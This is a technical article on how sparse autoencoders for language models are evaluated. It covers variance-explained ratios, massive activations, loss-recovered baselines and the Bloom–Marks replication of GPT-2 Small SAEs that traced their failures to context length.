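There are also exceptions that the medians don't show. Eight of the 24 Gemma Scope SAEs tested had ratios of about 1.25 or 1.56, all of them at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. One SAE at layer 21 of the 9B model has a total FVU of 0.18 and a content FVU of 0.28. In Gemma Scope 2, the ratio was above 2 at two of the three layers tested, even though the audit excluded special tokens there too.

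The ratio of 98.8 for Qwen-Scope reflects use of the SAEs outside their training conditions. *Qwen-Scope* explains that the team dropped activations with extremely large norms to stabilize training, and that in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B these came mostly from the first token of each text. The SAEs never trained on such tokens and fail badly on them. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, total FVU on unfiltered text was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the mean. After Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of the tokens, the ratio at layers 7 and 18 fell to about 1.03.

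Qwen-Scope's norm cutoff is unpublished, so the audit tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs removed the same tokens. At layer 30, the cutoffs of 5 and 10 removed 0.8% of tokens, but the cutoff of 20 removed none. One SAE at that layer explained 76% of the variance with a cutoff of 10 and 94% with a cutoff of 20. Reproducing a score for that layer therefore requires knowing which cutoff was used.

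### What dropping tokens does

Dropping the first position is the simplest fix, but it works only in models that keep their massive activations there. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 after excluding different tokens, with these results for its share of the variance:

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
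| Llama-3.1-8B, no opening marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first position reduces the share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stays at 99.7%, so other tokens in Qwen must also have massive activations. Pythia-1.4B has them at later positions too: about 2.9% of its tokens had very large norms, but only 1.3% were first in their text. The same happens in Llama when the text has no opening marker, so the tokenizer setting matters as much as the exclusion rule.

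In the Gemma-2-2B row, which used texts of up to 512 tokens, excluding special tokens cut PC1's share from 71% to 12%, but excluding the "first position" (position zero in the token array) changed nothing. Padding probably came before the shorter texts and moved the opening marker away from position zero. Excluding the marker by its identity rather than its position avoids this problem.

Exclusion can change the reported score a great deal. The standard GPT-2 SAEs explained 99.6% of the variance on all tokens but 90.6% on tokens below a norm cutoff, with the same weights in both cases. Text length has a similar effect because it sets how often first tokens occur. Delisle and Tan tested a released Pythia-160M SAE on texts of three lengths, without excluding any tokens:

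| Tokens per text | Variance in PC1 | Variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 97.6% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 93.7% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 88.1% | 17.8% |

The overall score gets worse as the texts get longer, but the score outside PC1 improves slightly. The short texts in the main experiments therefore probably make PC1 more dominant than it would be at the text lengths used to train large SAE suites.

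Excluding high-norm tokens from training also makes an SAE reconstruct those tokens poorly. GPT-2 SAEs trained without them did about as well as standard ones on ordinary tokens, but their FVU on all tokens was 3.5. Splicing these SAEs into the model at every position raised its cross-entropy loss to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. Anyone who uses such an SAE should keep the original activations at the excluded tokens.

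### Remedies and their costs

In a method they call bypass, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component from each centered activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact component back to the reconstruction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, bypass reduced error outside PC1 by 33.9% and delta loss by 44%. In the other models, the error fell by 0.8% to 4.9% and delta loss by 0.6% to about 11%, so Qwen is an extreme case. The share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose to at least 73% in every model that had shown the problem.

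Bypass requires retraining, and L0 doesn't count the one exact number per token that it passes around the latents. With $k$ reduced to 63 to compensate, the SAEs kept 68% to 80% of the improvement in three models and 99% in Qwen. Bypass also leaves PC1 unexplained, because no latent has to represent it. With bypass, the most important latents scored better in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen on automated tests of how well a written description predicts a latent's activity, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

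Whitening equalizes the variance of all directions, so PC1 no longer dominates training. Saraswatula and Klindt list this among its benefits, along with better-conditioned optimization. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening cut the error outside PC1 by 39.4%, while bypass with the same number of coefficients cut it by 37.6%. But total error rose to 2.4 times the standard value, since errors along PC1 count less in the training loss after whitening. The advantage was small elsewhere. In GPT-2, the error outside PC1 fell by less than 2% and the spliced model's loss rose slightly.

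Researchers can also record activations after the model's own normalization step. OSU NLP Group's *Bird MAE debugging*, a documentation page for an SAE library, recommends this after a case where one dimension dominated the residual stream. The SAE then reconstructs a layer's input instead of the residual stream, so researchers have to splice it in at a different point, and its scores are not comparable with those of residual stream SAEs.

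Reporting both scores takes the least work, since it requires only one principal component analysis and works on existing SAEs without retraining. Authors should also publish $w_1$ and their rule for choosing tokens, because both scores depend on which tokens are included. If a paper gives only total FVU, a reader with access to the model can measure $w_1$ on the same tokens and estimate the other score by dividing total FVU by $1 - w_1$. This estimate fails when the SAE reconstructs PC1 poorly, as the unfiltered Qwen-Scope SAEs did at layer 7.

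### Does the dominant direction belong in the score?

Critics could object that removing PC1 from the score ignores something the model needs, and there is strong evidence that the model does need it. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations to zero in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the model's predictions collapsed. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Some of these latents align with PC1. A new SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B activations, with the subspace spanned by these latents removed, learned far fewer such latents. This suggests that they reflect something in the residual stream and are not an artifact of SAE training.

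What the model needs from PC1 is often very simple, however. Setting the massive activations to their average values, instead of zero, left LLaMA2-7B's performance almost unchanged. Delisle and Tan ran a similar test on PC1. They replaced each token's PC1 value with the overall mean, or with the mean for tokens at the same position in a text, and measured the model's cross-entropy loss:

| Model | Unedited | Overall mean | Mean for the position |
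|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | 3.694 | 3.292 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |

In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, a lookup table with one number per position reproduces almost all of PC1's effect on the model's predictions. An SAE deserves little credit for learning that table, but doing so explains about 97% of the variance in GPT-2 and Llama. The objection is stronger for Qwen and Pythia, where PC1 also carries information about which later tokens have massive activations.

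Variance is a poor guide to the importance of PC1. PC1 holds 97% of the variance in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but replacing it with the overall mean raises the loss two and a half times as much in Llama as in GPT-2. The objection is a good reason to check that an SAE reconstructs PC1, especially before splicing the SAE into a model, but it doesn't justify using a single score in which PC1 can outweigh everything else by a factor of hundreds.

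## Reading the effect on the model: loss recovered, delta loss and their baselines

Variance is an unreliable guide to what the model uses, both along the first principal component and elsewhere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites an SAE that used 593 latents for the highest-variance direction at its site, even though that direction had no functional effect after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two latents for it. Splicing an SAE's reconstruction into the model directly tests the effect on predictions. Expressing the result as a percentage requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the same SAE's score from 85% to 97%.

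### Delta loss and KL divergence

The delta loss is $H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{\text{orig}}$, the model's loss with the SAE spliced in minus its loss on the same text without it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a delta loss of 0.3 multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35.

Some papers report only one of the two losses. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, gives the loss of the spliced model, averaged over 128,000 tokens. This loss is enough to rank SAEs on the same model and text, but a reader also needs $H_{\text{orig}}$ to know how much each SAE raised the loss. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports the difference between the two losses for GPT-2 Small, under the name cross-entropy degradation.

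Delta loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens. If the original model gives token $v$ probability $p_v$ and the spliced model gives it $q_v$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

averaged over positions in the text. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, whereas a delta loss of zero can hide changes that cancel. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the original model gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 in each of two contexts. If the spliced model gives 0.8 in one context and 0.3125 in the other, the average loss is 0.693 before and after, so the delta loss is zero. The KL divergence is 0.22 in the first context and 0.08 in the second.

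On text sampled from the original model itself, the expected delta loss equals the KL divergence. On human text they can differ, and delta loss can even be negative if the SAE improves the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that both measures followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error when they fixed L0 and varied only the number of latents. But at equal reconstruction error, TopK SAEs harmed GPT-2 Small's predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions, so reconstruction error alone doesn't determine how much an SAE harms predictions.

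### One SAE, four scores

Loss recovered places the delta loss on a scale where some crude intervention scores 0% and the untouched model scores 100%. If $H_b$ is the loss under that baseline intervention, then

$$R_b = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_b - H_{\text{orig}}} = \frac{H_b - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_b - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the calculation as three runs of the model: one with the original activations, one with the reconstructions and one with zeros. For mean ablation, the third run uses the dataset mean vector at every token instead of zeros. All three runs must cover the same tokens.

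A hypothetical model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.3 with the SAE, 12 with zero ablation and 5 with mean ablation.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delta loss | 3.3 − 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | 1 − 0.3 / 9 | 96.7% |
| Loss recovered, mean ablation | 1 − 0.3 / 2 | 85% |
| Unanchored score | 2 − 3.3 / 3.0 | 90% |

Multiplying the unrecovered share by the ratio of the two ablations' loss increases converts between the two kinds of loss recovered. Here zero ablation raises the loss 9/2 times as much as mean ablation, so an unrecovered 3.3% under zero ablation becomes 15% under mean ablation. Both ablated losses depend on the model, the site and the text but not on the SAE, so anyone who can run the model can measure them.

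*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al.), the conference version of the Gated SAE paper, argues that zero ablation is too poor a baseline and that mean ablation is easier to justify. As L0 approaches zero, an SAE can output little more than a constant, and the best constant is roughly the mean. An SAE that outputs the mean without using any latents scores about 0% under mean ablation, but in the example above it scores $(12-5)/(12-3)$, or 78%, under zero ablation.

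*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses mean ablation to test whether the reconstruction is necessary as well as sufficient. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and the paper measures the gap between the log-probabilities of the two names. The test deletes the reconstruction and keeps the SAE's error, replacing $x$ with $\mu + (x - \hat{x})$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation on the task. If replacing $x$ with $\mu$ alone lowers the gap from 4 to 0, but deleting the reconstruction lowers it only to 1, then a quarter of the effect remains in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. Loss recovered doesn't measure this, because it is computed with the error removed.

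Mean ablation also has weaknesses. The mean depends on which texts and tokens go into it, and massive activations can make mean ablation very destructive, as in the test on Qwen-2.5-7B's first principal component. But at one attention site in Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that mean ablation *lowered* the loss, apparently because the text differed from Gemma's training data. The denominator of $R_b$ is then negative. With an original loss of 2.54, a mean-ablated loss of 2.53 and a spliced loss of 2.55, the formula gives 200% for an SAE that made the predictions worse. Even under zero ablation, some SAEs at that site scored above 100%.

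The unanchored score in the table divides by the model's own loss and involves no ablation. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, defines it as

$$2 - \frac{H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_{\text{orig}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the loss is unchanged, and 0 means that it has doubled. According to the log, this score isn't comparable with ablation-based scores without conversion, and differences in the models' own losses can distort comparisons between models. For example, the same delta loss of 0.3 gives a score of 0.9 for a model with a loss of 3.0 but 0.85 for a better model with a loss of 2.0.

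This affects the log's main comparison. With eight active latents in a middle layer, an SAE on Pythia-70M explained 81% of the variance and scored 0.340, while one on Pythia-410M explained 96% and scored 0.235. The models' losses rose by 66% and 76.5% respectively. If the smaller model's original loss was more than 16% higher than the larger one's, which is quite possible, its loss rose by more in nats and the order reverses. The confidence intervals also overlap, and each SAE trained on only 10 million tokens. In a check with 32 active latents and 100 million tokens, the larger model scored higher, 0.920 to 0.898. The log gives better evidence that an SAE can explain most of the variance and still badly damage the model than that the damage grows with model size.

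### Why zero ablation flatters residual-stream SAEs

Zeroing the output of one MLP layer removes one term from the residual stream and leaves what the other layers have written, so the model often predicts almost as well as before. Zeroing the residual stream removes the token embedding and the output of every layer so far. The denominator of loss recovered is therefore usually much larger for the residual stream, and the same delta loss gives a much higher score.

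Rajamanoharan and colleagues publish the losses needed to see how large this effect is. Gemma-7B has a loss of 2.54 on their text. The table converts a delta loss of 0.02 into loss recovered at each site, using their zero-ablated losses:

| Layer | MLP output: loss if zeroed | Score | Attention output: loss if zeroed | Score | Residual stream: loss if zeroed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
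| 6 | 2.78 | 91.4% | 2.73 | 89.3% | 16.15 | 99.9% |
| 13 | 2.59 | 55.8% | 2.56 | −43% | 30.36 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 2.69 | 86.3% | 2.57 | 33.3% | 19.59 | 99.9% |
| 27 | 26.11 | 99.9% | 3.08 | 96.3% | 12.45 | 99.8% |

The same damage to the model's predictions can give a loss recovered score anywhere from −43% to 99.9%, depending on the ablated loss at the site. Zeroing an MLP's output is usually less destructive than zeroing the residual stream, but at layer 27 it is more destructive. Readers should therefore look up the ablated loss at each site instead of inferring it from the type of site.

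Most of the residual-stream baselines are also worse than uniform guessing. A model that gave equal probability to each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 256{,}000$, or about 12.45 nats. Zeroing the stream after the last layer produces exactly this loss, because the output then contains no information. At the three earlier layers the loss is well above 12.45, so the zeroed model assigns high probability to wrong tokens. An SAE at those layers therefore gets some credit just for bringing the loss down to 12.45, which uniform guessing would also achieve.

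Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from 2024, gives a real case. The team spliced a residual-stream SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of around 60 into GPT-2 XL. The loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06, while zero ablation raised it above 10. Taking 10 as the baseline gives

$$1 - \frac{3.06 - 2.88}{10 - 2.88} = 1 - \frac{0.18}{7.12} \approx 97.5\%$$

which matches the reported figure of around 97.5%. A baseline of 12 would give 98.0%. The researchers did not think this was a particularly high-quality SAE, because most of its latents never activated. The delta loss of 0.18 corresponds to a 20% rise in perplexity and gives a more sober impression than the percentage.

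Loss recovered and delta loss can rank sites in opposite orders. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs tend to have much higher loss recovered than SAEs at other sites, even though residual-stream SAEs increased the loss the most in *Gemma Scope*. They therefore suggest reporting the raw delta loss, which is comparable across sites within one model.

### A score of 98.2% and a tenth of the compute

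Gao and colleagues object to zero ablation for the same reason. Zeroing the residual stream does so much harm that even an SAE that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can score well. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. They put that number in a footnote and instead reported in the main text that, with the SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

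The two figures are compatible because language models improve slowly as compute grows. A common form for the relation between loss and training compute $C$ is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-a}$$

where $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes. To find the compute equivalent of a spliced model, researchers look up the $C$ at which this curve reaches $H_{\text{SAE}}$ and divide it by the compute that the original model used.

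In an invented example, zeroing the stream raises the loss by 10 nats, so a loss recovered of 98.2% means a delta loss of 0.18 nats. The original model's loss is 1.5 nats above the floor, and the exponent $a$ is 0.05. Cutting training compute to a tenth would multiply that 1.5 by $10^{0.05}$, or 1.12, which also raises the loss by 0.18 nats. The spliced model therefore has the same loss as one trained with 10% of the compute. If the exponent were 0.1, the same rise would correspond to 32% of the compute.

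Compute-equivalence has an advantage over loss recovered because it compares the spliced model with working language models, whereas loss recovered uses a broken one as its baseline. This makes a result such as losing 90% of a training run easy to understand. For a single model, though, compute-equivalence only converts delta loss to another scale, so it ranks SAEs in the same order. It also penalizes SAEs on strong models, whose loss curves have flattened so far that a small rise in loss corresponds to a large share of the compute. Two models with the same average loss may also fail on different things. A smaller model is generally less knowledgeable and skilled, while a spliced model might lose only the rare concepts that its SAE has no latents for.

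Most outsiders can't calculate compute-equivalence, either. They would need the losses, measured on the same text, of several models trained with the same recipe, data and tokenizer on different compute budgets. OpenAI had such a series for GPT-4. Researchers could fit a rough curve to the open Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and share their training data. But those models all trained on about the same number of tokens, so the curve would not show the best loss attainable at each budget and would not be equivalent to OpenAI's. Compute-equivalence is a good way for a laboratory to explain how much its SAE leaves out, but delta loss is a more practical standard for published comparisons.

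### How the zero baseline spread

The baseline made more sense in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where it began. Bricken and colleagues studied the only MLP layer of a one-layer model, and zeroing its neurons amounts to removing the layer's contribution. Their score therefore measures how much of the MLP's improvement in prediction remains after splicing. Their main SAE scored 79%, which means that splicing it in increased the loss 21% as much as removing the layer did. The best-scoring SAE they mention, which had 131,072 latents instead of 4,096, recovered 94.5%.

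Bricken and colleagues advised taking these numbers with "a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further percentage point would need more latents than the last, and they didn't believe all their latents were interpretable. A reconstruction can preserve the model's predictions, and so score highly, even if nobody understands the latents.

In 2024, the Gated SAE paper applied the same formula to attention outputs and residual streams in much larger models. Rajamanoharan and colleagues listed the formula's faults in an appendix, and their next paper, on JumpReLU, reported delta loss instead. Karvonen and colleagues kept the formula in SAEBench, defining loss recovered with zero ablation, as did Brzozowski and Chung in 2026. Delisle and Tan reported delta loss the same year. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists both the zero-ablation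 and mean-ablation versions as current and treats their scores as not comparable.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports one SAE's loss recovered as a percentage of another's. This further ratio can make the result harder to read and the damage seem milder. The paper tests SAEs whose decoder columns are mostly zeros on residual streams. On Qwen2.5-3B, the most compressed version uses 293 times fewer learned decoder values and retains 84% of the ordinary SAE's loss recovered. Even if the ordinary SAE scored 100%, the compressed one would leave 16% of the zero-ablation damage unrecovered. At a site where zero ablation raises the loss by 10 nats, that is a delta loss of 1.6, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to a fifth.

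There is still a reasonable case for keeping zero ablation. It makes new results easier to compare with those published since 2023, and it requires no dataset mean, so two groups with the same model and text should get the same baseline. Using it instead of mean ablation also leaves rankings within a site unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that delta loss and both versions of loss recovered differ only by a linear rescaling and a shift, so their plots for each site would look the same with any of the three metrics, apart from the labels on the vertical axis. This holds as long as the model, site and text stay fixed and the mean-ablated loss is above the original.

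Delta loss can also mislead. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, an SAE that always output zeros in place of the attention output would have a delta loss of only 0.014, which looks excellent beside the 0.18 in GPT-2 XL. Its loss recovered would be 0%, which makes the failure obvious. The best solution is to publish the original, spliced and ablated losses together, since readers can use them to calculate every score except KL divergence and compute-equivalence.

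### Undoing the scaling before splicing

These scores are only valid if the spliced vector is in the same units as the model's activations. Researchers must therefore reverse any scaling or per-token normalization before the remaining layers run, unless they have already folded it into the SAE's weights. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoided this step for their baseline SAEs on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B by dividing the reconstruction loss by the mean squared norm instead of normalizing the activations.

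Suppose the residual stream has a length of 100, each later layer adds a vector of length 10, and the SAE works on activations divided by 100. If the researcher forgets to multiply the SAE's output by 100, the spliced stream has a length of 1. The next layer normalizes its input, so it still computes roughly the right output, but it adds a vector of length 10 to a stream of length 1. If the two are perpendicular, the reconstruction now makes up 1% of the stream's squared length instead of 99%. After that, the model runs almost as if someone had zeroed the stream, and loss recovered falls towards 0% however good the SAE is.

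The mistake is harder to notice at other sites. Making an MLP's output 100 times too small is close to zero-ablating that MLP. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, zero ablation raises the loss by only 0.045 nats, which could pass for a good delta loss. After the last layer, the model's final normalization almost completely cancels a constant factor, so the loss barely changes.

Omitting other parts of the activation can be just as harmful. If someone using Delisle and Tan's bypass method forgot to add the first principal component back, that component would be set to its overall mean on every token, which is the same edit that did so much damage in Qwen-2.5-7B.

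Researchers can catch most of these errors by running the original activations through the scaling and unscaling steps without the SAE, then splicing the result into the model. The delta loss should be zero, apart from rounding. At the last layer, the loss is insensitive to scale, so they should compare the result directly with the original activations.

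## How unstated choices surfaced: the published record and one failed replication

Readers can correct for a choice of scale, denominator or baseline only if they know what it was. SAE releases have often omitted at least one of these details. In February 2024, two researchers got very different losses for the same SAEs, and it took a long public exchange to find out why.

### What the releases disclosed

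*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs on small open models a few weeks before Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Later that year, Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* repeated Anthropic's experiment on an open one-layer model. The table compares these two with three releases from 2024, based on how each describes its own method and training. "Not needed" means the work reports the model's loss or perplexity directly, without an ablation.

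| Release | Input scale | Error denominator | Ablation baseline | Training tokens | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Absent | Absent | Not needed | Stated: 5–50 million | Absent |
| Nanda, 2023 | Absent | No error reported | Stated: zero, with mean for comparison | Stated: 2 billion | Stated: 128 |
| Bloom, 2024 | Absent | Found only in code | Not needed | Stated: 300 million | Only in comments and on a linked site |
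| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Stated | Stated | Stated in a footnote | Stated: 40 billion for the largest SAE | Stated: 64 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Stated | Stated | Not needed | Stated: 4–16 billion | Stated for evaluation (1,024), not for training |

Cunningham and colleagues plot the unexplained share of the variance without giving a formula, so readers can't tell whether they subtracted the mean. The choice matters more than usual because their decoder has no bias. With no latents active, the SAE outputs the zero vector, so it has to use latents to represent the mean activation.

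Their measure of the effect on the model is easier to interpret. Splicing an SAE into layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised perplexity from 25 to 40, a delta loss of $\ln(40/25)$, or 0.47 nats. If zero ablation had given a loss of 12, the SAE would have recovered about 95% of the loss. But the paper reports the two perplexities without an L0, so the result can't be plotted on a sparsity-fidelity curve.

Nanda's SAE recovered 92% of the loss relative to zero ablation. Nanda's post also gives mean ablation's score on the same scale, 25%, so the SAE's score can be converted to a mean-ablation baseline. Mean ablation increases the loss by 75% as much as zero ablation does, so the unrecovered 8% becomes 8/75, or 10.7%, and the loss recovered relative to mean ablation is 89.3%.

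Readers' complaints sometimes led authors to disclose more. In a forum comment, Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the Gated SAE paper, conceded that the team had kept zero ablation mostly for continuity with Anthropic's work. He said an updated version of the paper would list the raw losses so that anyone could rescale the scores.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* states its scaling rule in the main text, but mentions only in a footnote that the L1 coefficient of 5 has meaning only relative to that rule. The paper reports only that its three SAEs have fewer than 300 active latents and explain at least 65% of the variance, so readers can't tell from these bounds which of the three is best. The scaling rule sets the mean squared norm of the activations to the width of the residual stream. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders don't know this width and can't convert a squared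 error in scaled units into a share of the mean squared norm.

Lieberum and colleagues disclosed more than most, including the number of sequences they evaluated on (2,048), but their section on training omits the length of the training sequences. The evaluation text came from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Google's first Gemma models. Google has not released that data, so outsiders can't repeat the evaluation exactly.

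Disclosure has not improved steadily since then. In 2026, *Qwen-Scope* gave neither a scaling rule nor the norm cutoff for the tokens it dropped.

### Two evaluations of the same SAEs

Joseph Bloom released the twelve GPT-2 Small SAEs on 2 February 2024. The post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, lists L0, variance explained and spliced loss for each one. Later that month Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher with separate SAE code, re-evaluated the SAEs for two layers picked more or less at random. Marks ran the evaluation twice, the second time on OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom used for training.

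| Layer | Evaluation | L0 | L1 total | Variance explained | Latents ever active | Spliced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bloom | 14.7 | 41.0 | 98.4% | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 1 | Marks, first run | 17.5 | 44 | 92% | 54% | 5.95 |
| 1 | Marks, OpenWebText | 15 | 40 | 95% | 46% | 6.45 |
| 7 | Bloom | 57.3 | 138.1 | 93.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 7 | Marks, first run | 65.4 | 137 | 82% | 95% | 4.29 |
| 7 | Marks, OpenWebText | 59.2 | 125 | 86% | 96% | 4.38 |

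L0 and the L1 totals agreed fairly well, especially on OpenWebText, which suggested that both researchers had loaded the same SAEs correctly. But the spliced losses differed greatly. GPT-2 Small has a normal loss of about 3.3, so the delta losses work out to about 0.03 and 0.15 in Bloom's results and 2.65 and 0.99 in Marks's first run. A delta loss of 2.65 multiplies perplexity by 14, which would make the layer 1 SAE almost useless for splicing.

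### Differences in bookkeeping

The gap in active latents arose because Marks had counted a latent as alive only if it was active somewhere in a batch of 8,192 tokens. A latent active on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of not appearing in such a batch, and one active on one token in 100,000 has a 92% chance. Marks accepted that Bloom's figures were probably right.

Marks found that Bloom's code for variance explained did not subtract the mean activation before calculating the variance. Bloom agreed that this was a mistake but got very similar scores after correcting it, so the error probably explains little of the gap. For the error to explain the whole gap on OpenWebText, the mean vector would have to account for about 67% of the mean squared norm at layer 1 and 51% at layer 7, and correcting the formula would then have changed Bloom's scores noticeably. The exchange never fully explains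 the rest of the difference.

Marks called the difference in variance explained, 98% against 92%, slight. That is fair, but the unexplained share in Marks's first run was about five times Bloom's.

Bloom and Marks also reported different values of MSE. Bloom's were in *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, a training report linked from the post. Marks traced the difference to Bloom's code, which, unlike Marks's, divided the squared error by the variance of the activations in each batch. Both had also averaged over the entries of the activation instead of summing, which made Bloom's values 768 times smaller and those for Marks's own SAEs, trained on a narrower model, 512 times smaller.

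On OpenWebText, Marks measured an MSE of 0.069 at layer 1 and 0.81 at layer 7. Multiplying by 768 gives summed errors of 53 and 622. The error at layer 7 is almost twelve times as large, but the unexplained share of variance is less than three times as large (14% versus 5%). Most of the difference in MSE comes from the larger variance of the activations at layer 7.

Even the division by variance may not be quite what the code did. A later commenter quoted a line that divides by the square root of the summed squares of the centered activation. The training loss would then be

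$$\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\|x-\bar{x}\|_2} + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

up to a constant factor on the first term. Both terms then grow in proportion to the activations, so the balance between them does not depend on input scale.

If the quoted line was in the version that trained the released SAEs, the L1 coefficient had the same effect at every scale, so the explanation in Bloom's post for why L0 rises with depth is wrong.

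### Tracking down the spliced loss

Marks thought a bug was equally likely on either side. The first suspected cause was padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length. If Bloom had included padding in the average, the loss would have looked too good, because padding is easy to predict.

Bloom first suspected that the final batch was small and unrepresentative, but averaging over more batches again gave low losses. Text generated with an SAE in place also seemed about as good as usual, which was hard to reconcile with a loss near 6. Bloom then suggested that Marks might have taken activations from the wrong place in the model or used different text, and put the probability of some simple bug at 80%.

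Marks had already checked that two software libraries returned the same activations, which made the wrong-site explanation unlikely. The dataset was not the cause, because when Marks switched to OpenWebText, the reconstruction error fell but the spliced loss at layer 1 rose from 5.95 to 6.45. It was still reasonable to suspect the text, and Lieberum and colleagues later found that delta loss varied across parts of the Pile, a large text collection. It was lowest on formulaic mathematics and highest on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament.

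The two then exchanged SAEs. Bloom loaded one that Marks had trained and got a high L0 and a large error. Bloom then added the decoder bias to the input, which cancelled the subtraction in Bloom's code, and got reasonable results. Bloom concluded that Marks's SAEs did not subtract the bias. Marks replied with the lines of code that do subtract it. Bloom tried the fix on all of Marks's residual stream SAEs, found that it helped only some of them, and withdrew the explanation.

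Marks also proposed the check described earlier, splicing in the original activations to see whether the loss stayed at 3.3. This check could not have revealed the cause, because both programs spliced activations correctly.

Logan Riggs, who co-wrote the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, had loaded Bloom's SAEs and got results close to Bloom's, but noticed that performance fell markedly beyond 128 tokens. Bloom had trained and evaluated the SAEs on contexts of 128 tokens, while Marks had measured the spliced loss on contexts of any length. When Marks restricted the evaluation to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's.

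### What longer contexts revealed

The write-up's omission of the context length concealed a real limit of the SAEs. GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens at once, but using these SAEs on ordinary documents would have badly degraded GPT-2's performance after the first 128 tokens, despite the published delta loss of 0.03.

An average over positions can hide or exaggerate this, depending on the length of the texts. Suppose an SAE has a delta loss of 0.03 on the first 128 positions and 3.6 on every later one. Its average delta loss is 0.03 on texts of 128 tokens, 1.8 on texts of 256 and 3.15 on texts of 1,024. The last figure equals Marks's result for layer 1 on OpenWebText, although the texts in that run varied in length.

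Other researchers soon tested the same SAEs on 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText with a context length of 1,024. L0, the L1 total, squared error and delta loss were normal up to position 128 and then rose sharply, especially in the early layers. Activations were slightly smaller at late positions than at early ones, so input scale did not cause the rise. The rise in L0 suggests that Marks's L0 figures, which agreed with Bloom's, came from shorter contexts than the spliced losses did.

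The most likely explanation is that Bloom's SAEs were trained on inputs containing only the first 128 of GPT-2's 1,024 position vectors. The model adds one of these learned vectors to each token's own vector at the start of the residual stream. This explanation fits the first SAE well, because its input is just the sum of the two vectors. It is less convincing for later layers, where activations are about ten times as large and the position vector is a small part of them.

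Marks found that an SAE trained on Pythia-70M, also with contexts of at most 128 tokens, did not fail on longer ones. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which encode position inside the attention calculation instead of adding a vector to the residual stream. This supports the explanation, but the two SAEs also differed in their training texts. Marks had used texts of varying length, with padding before the shorter ones, and suggested that this might also have helped. Training GPT-2 SAEs on longer contexts would be a more direct test, and Bloom planned to try it.

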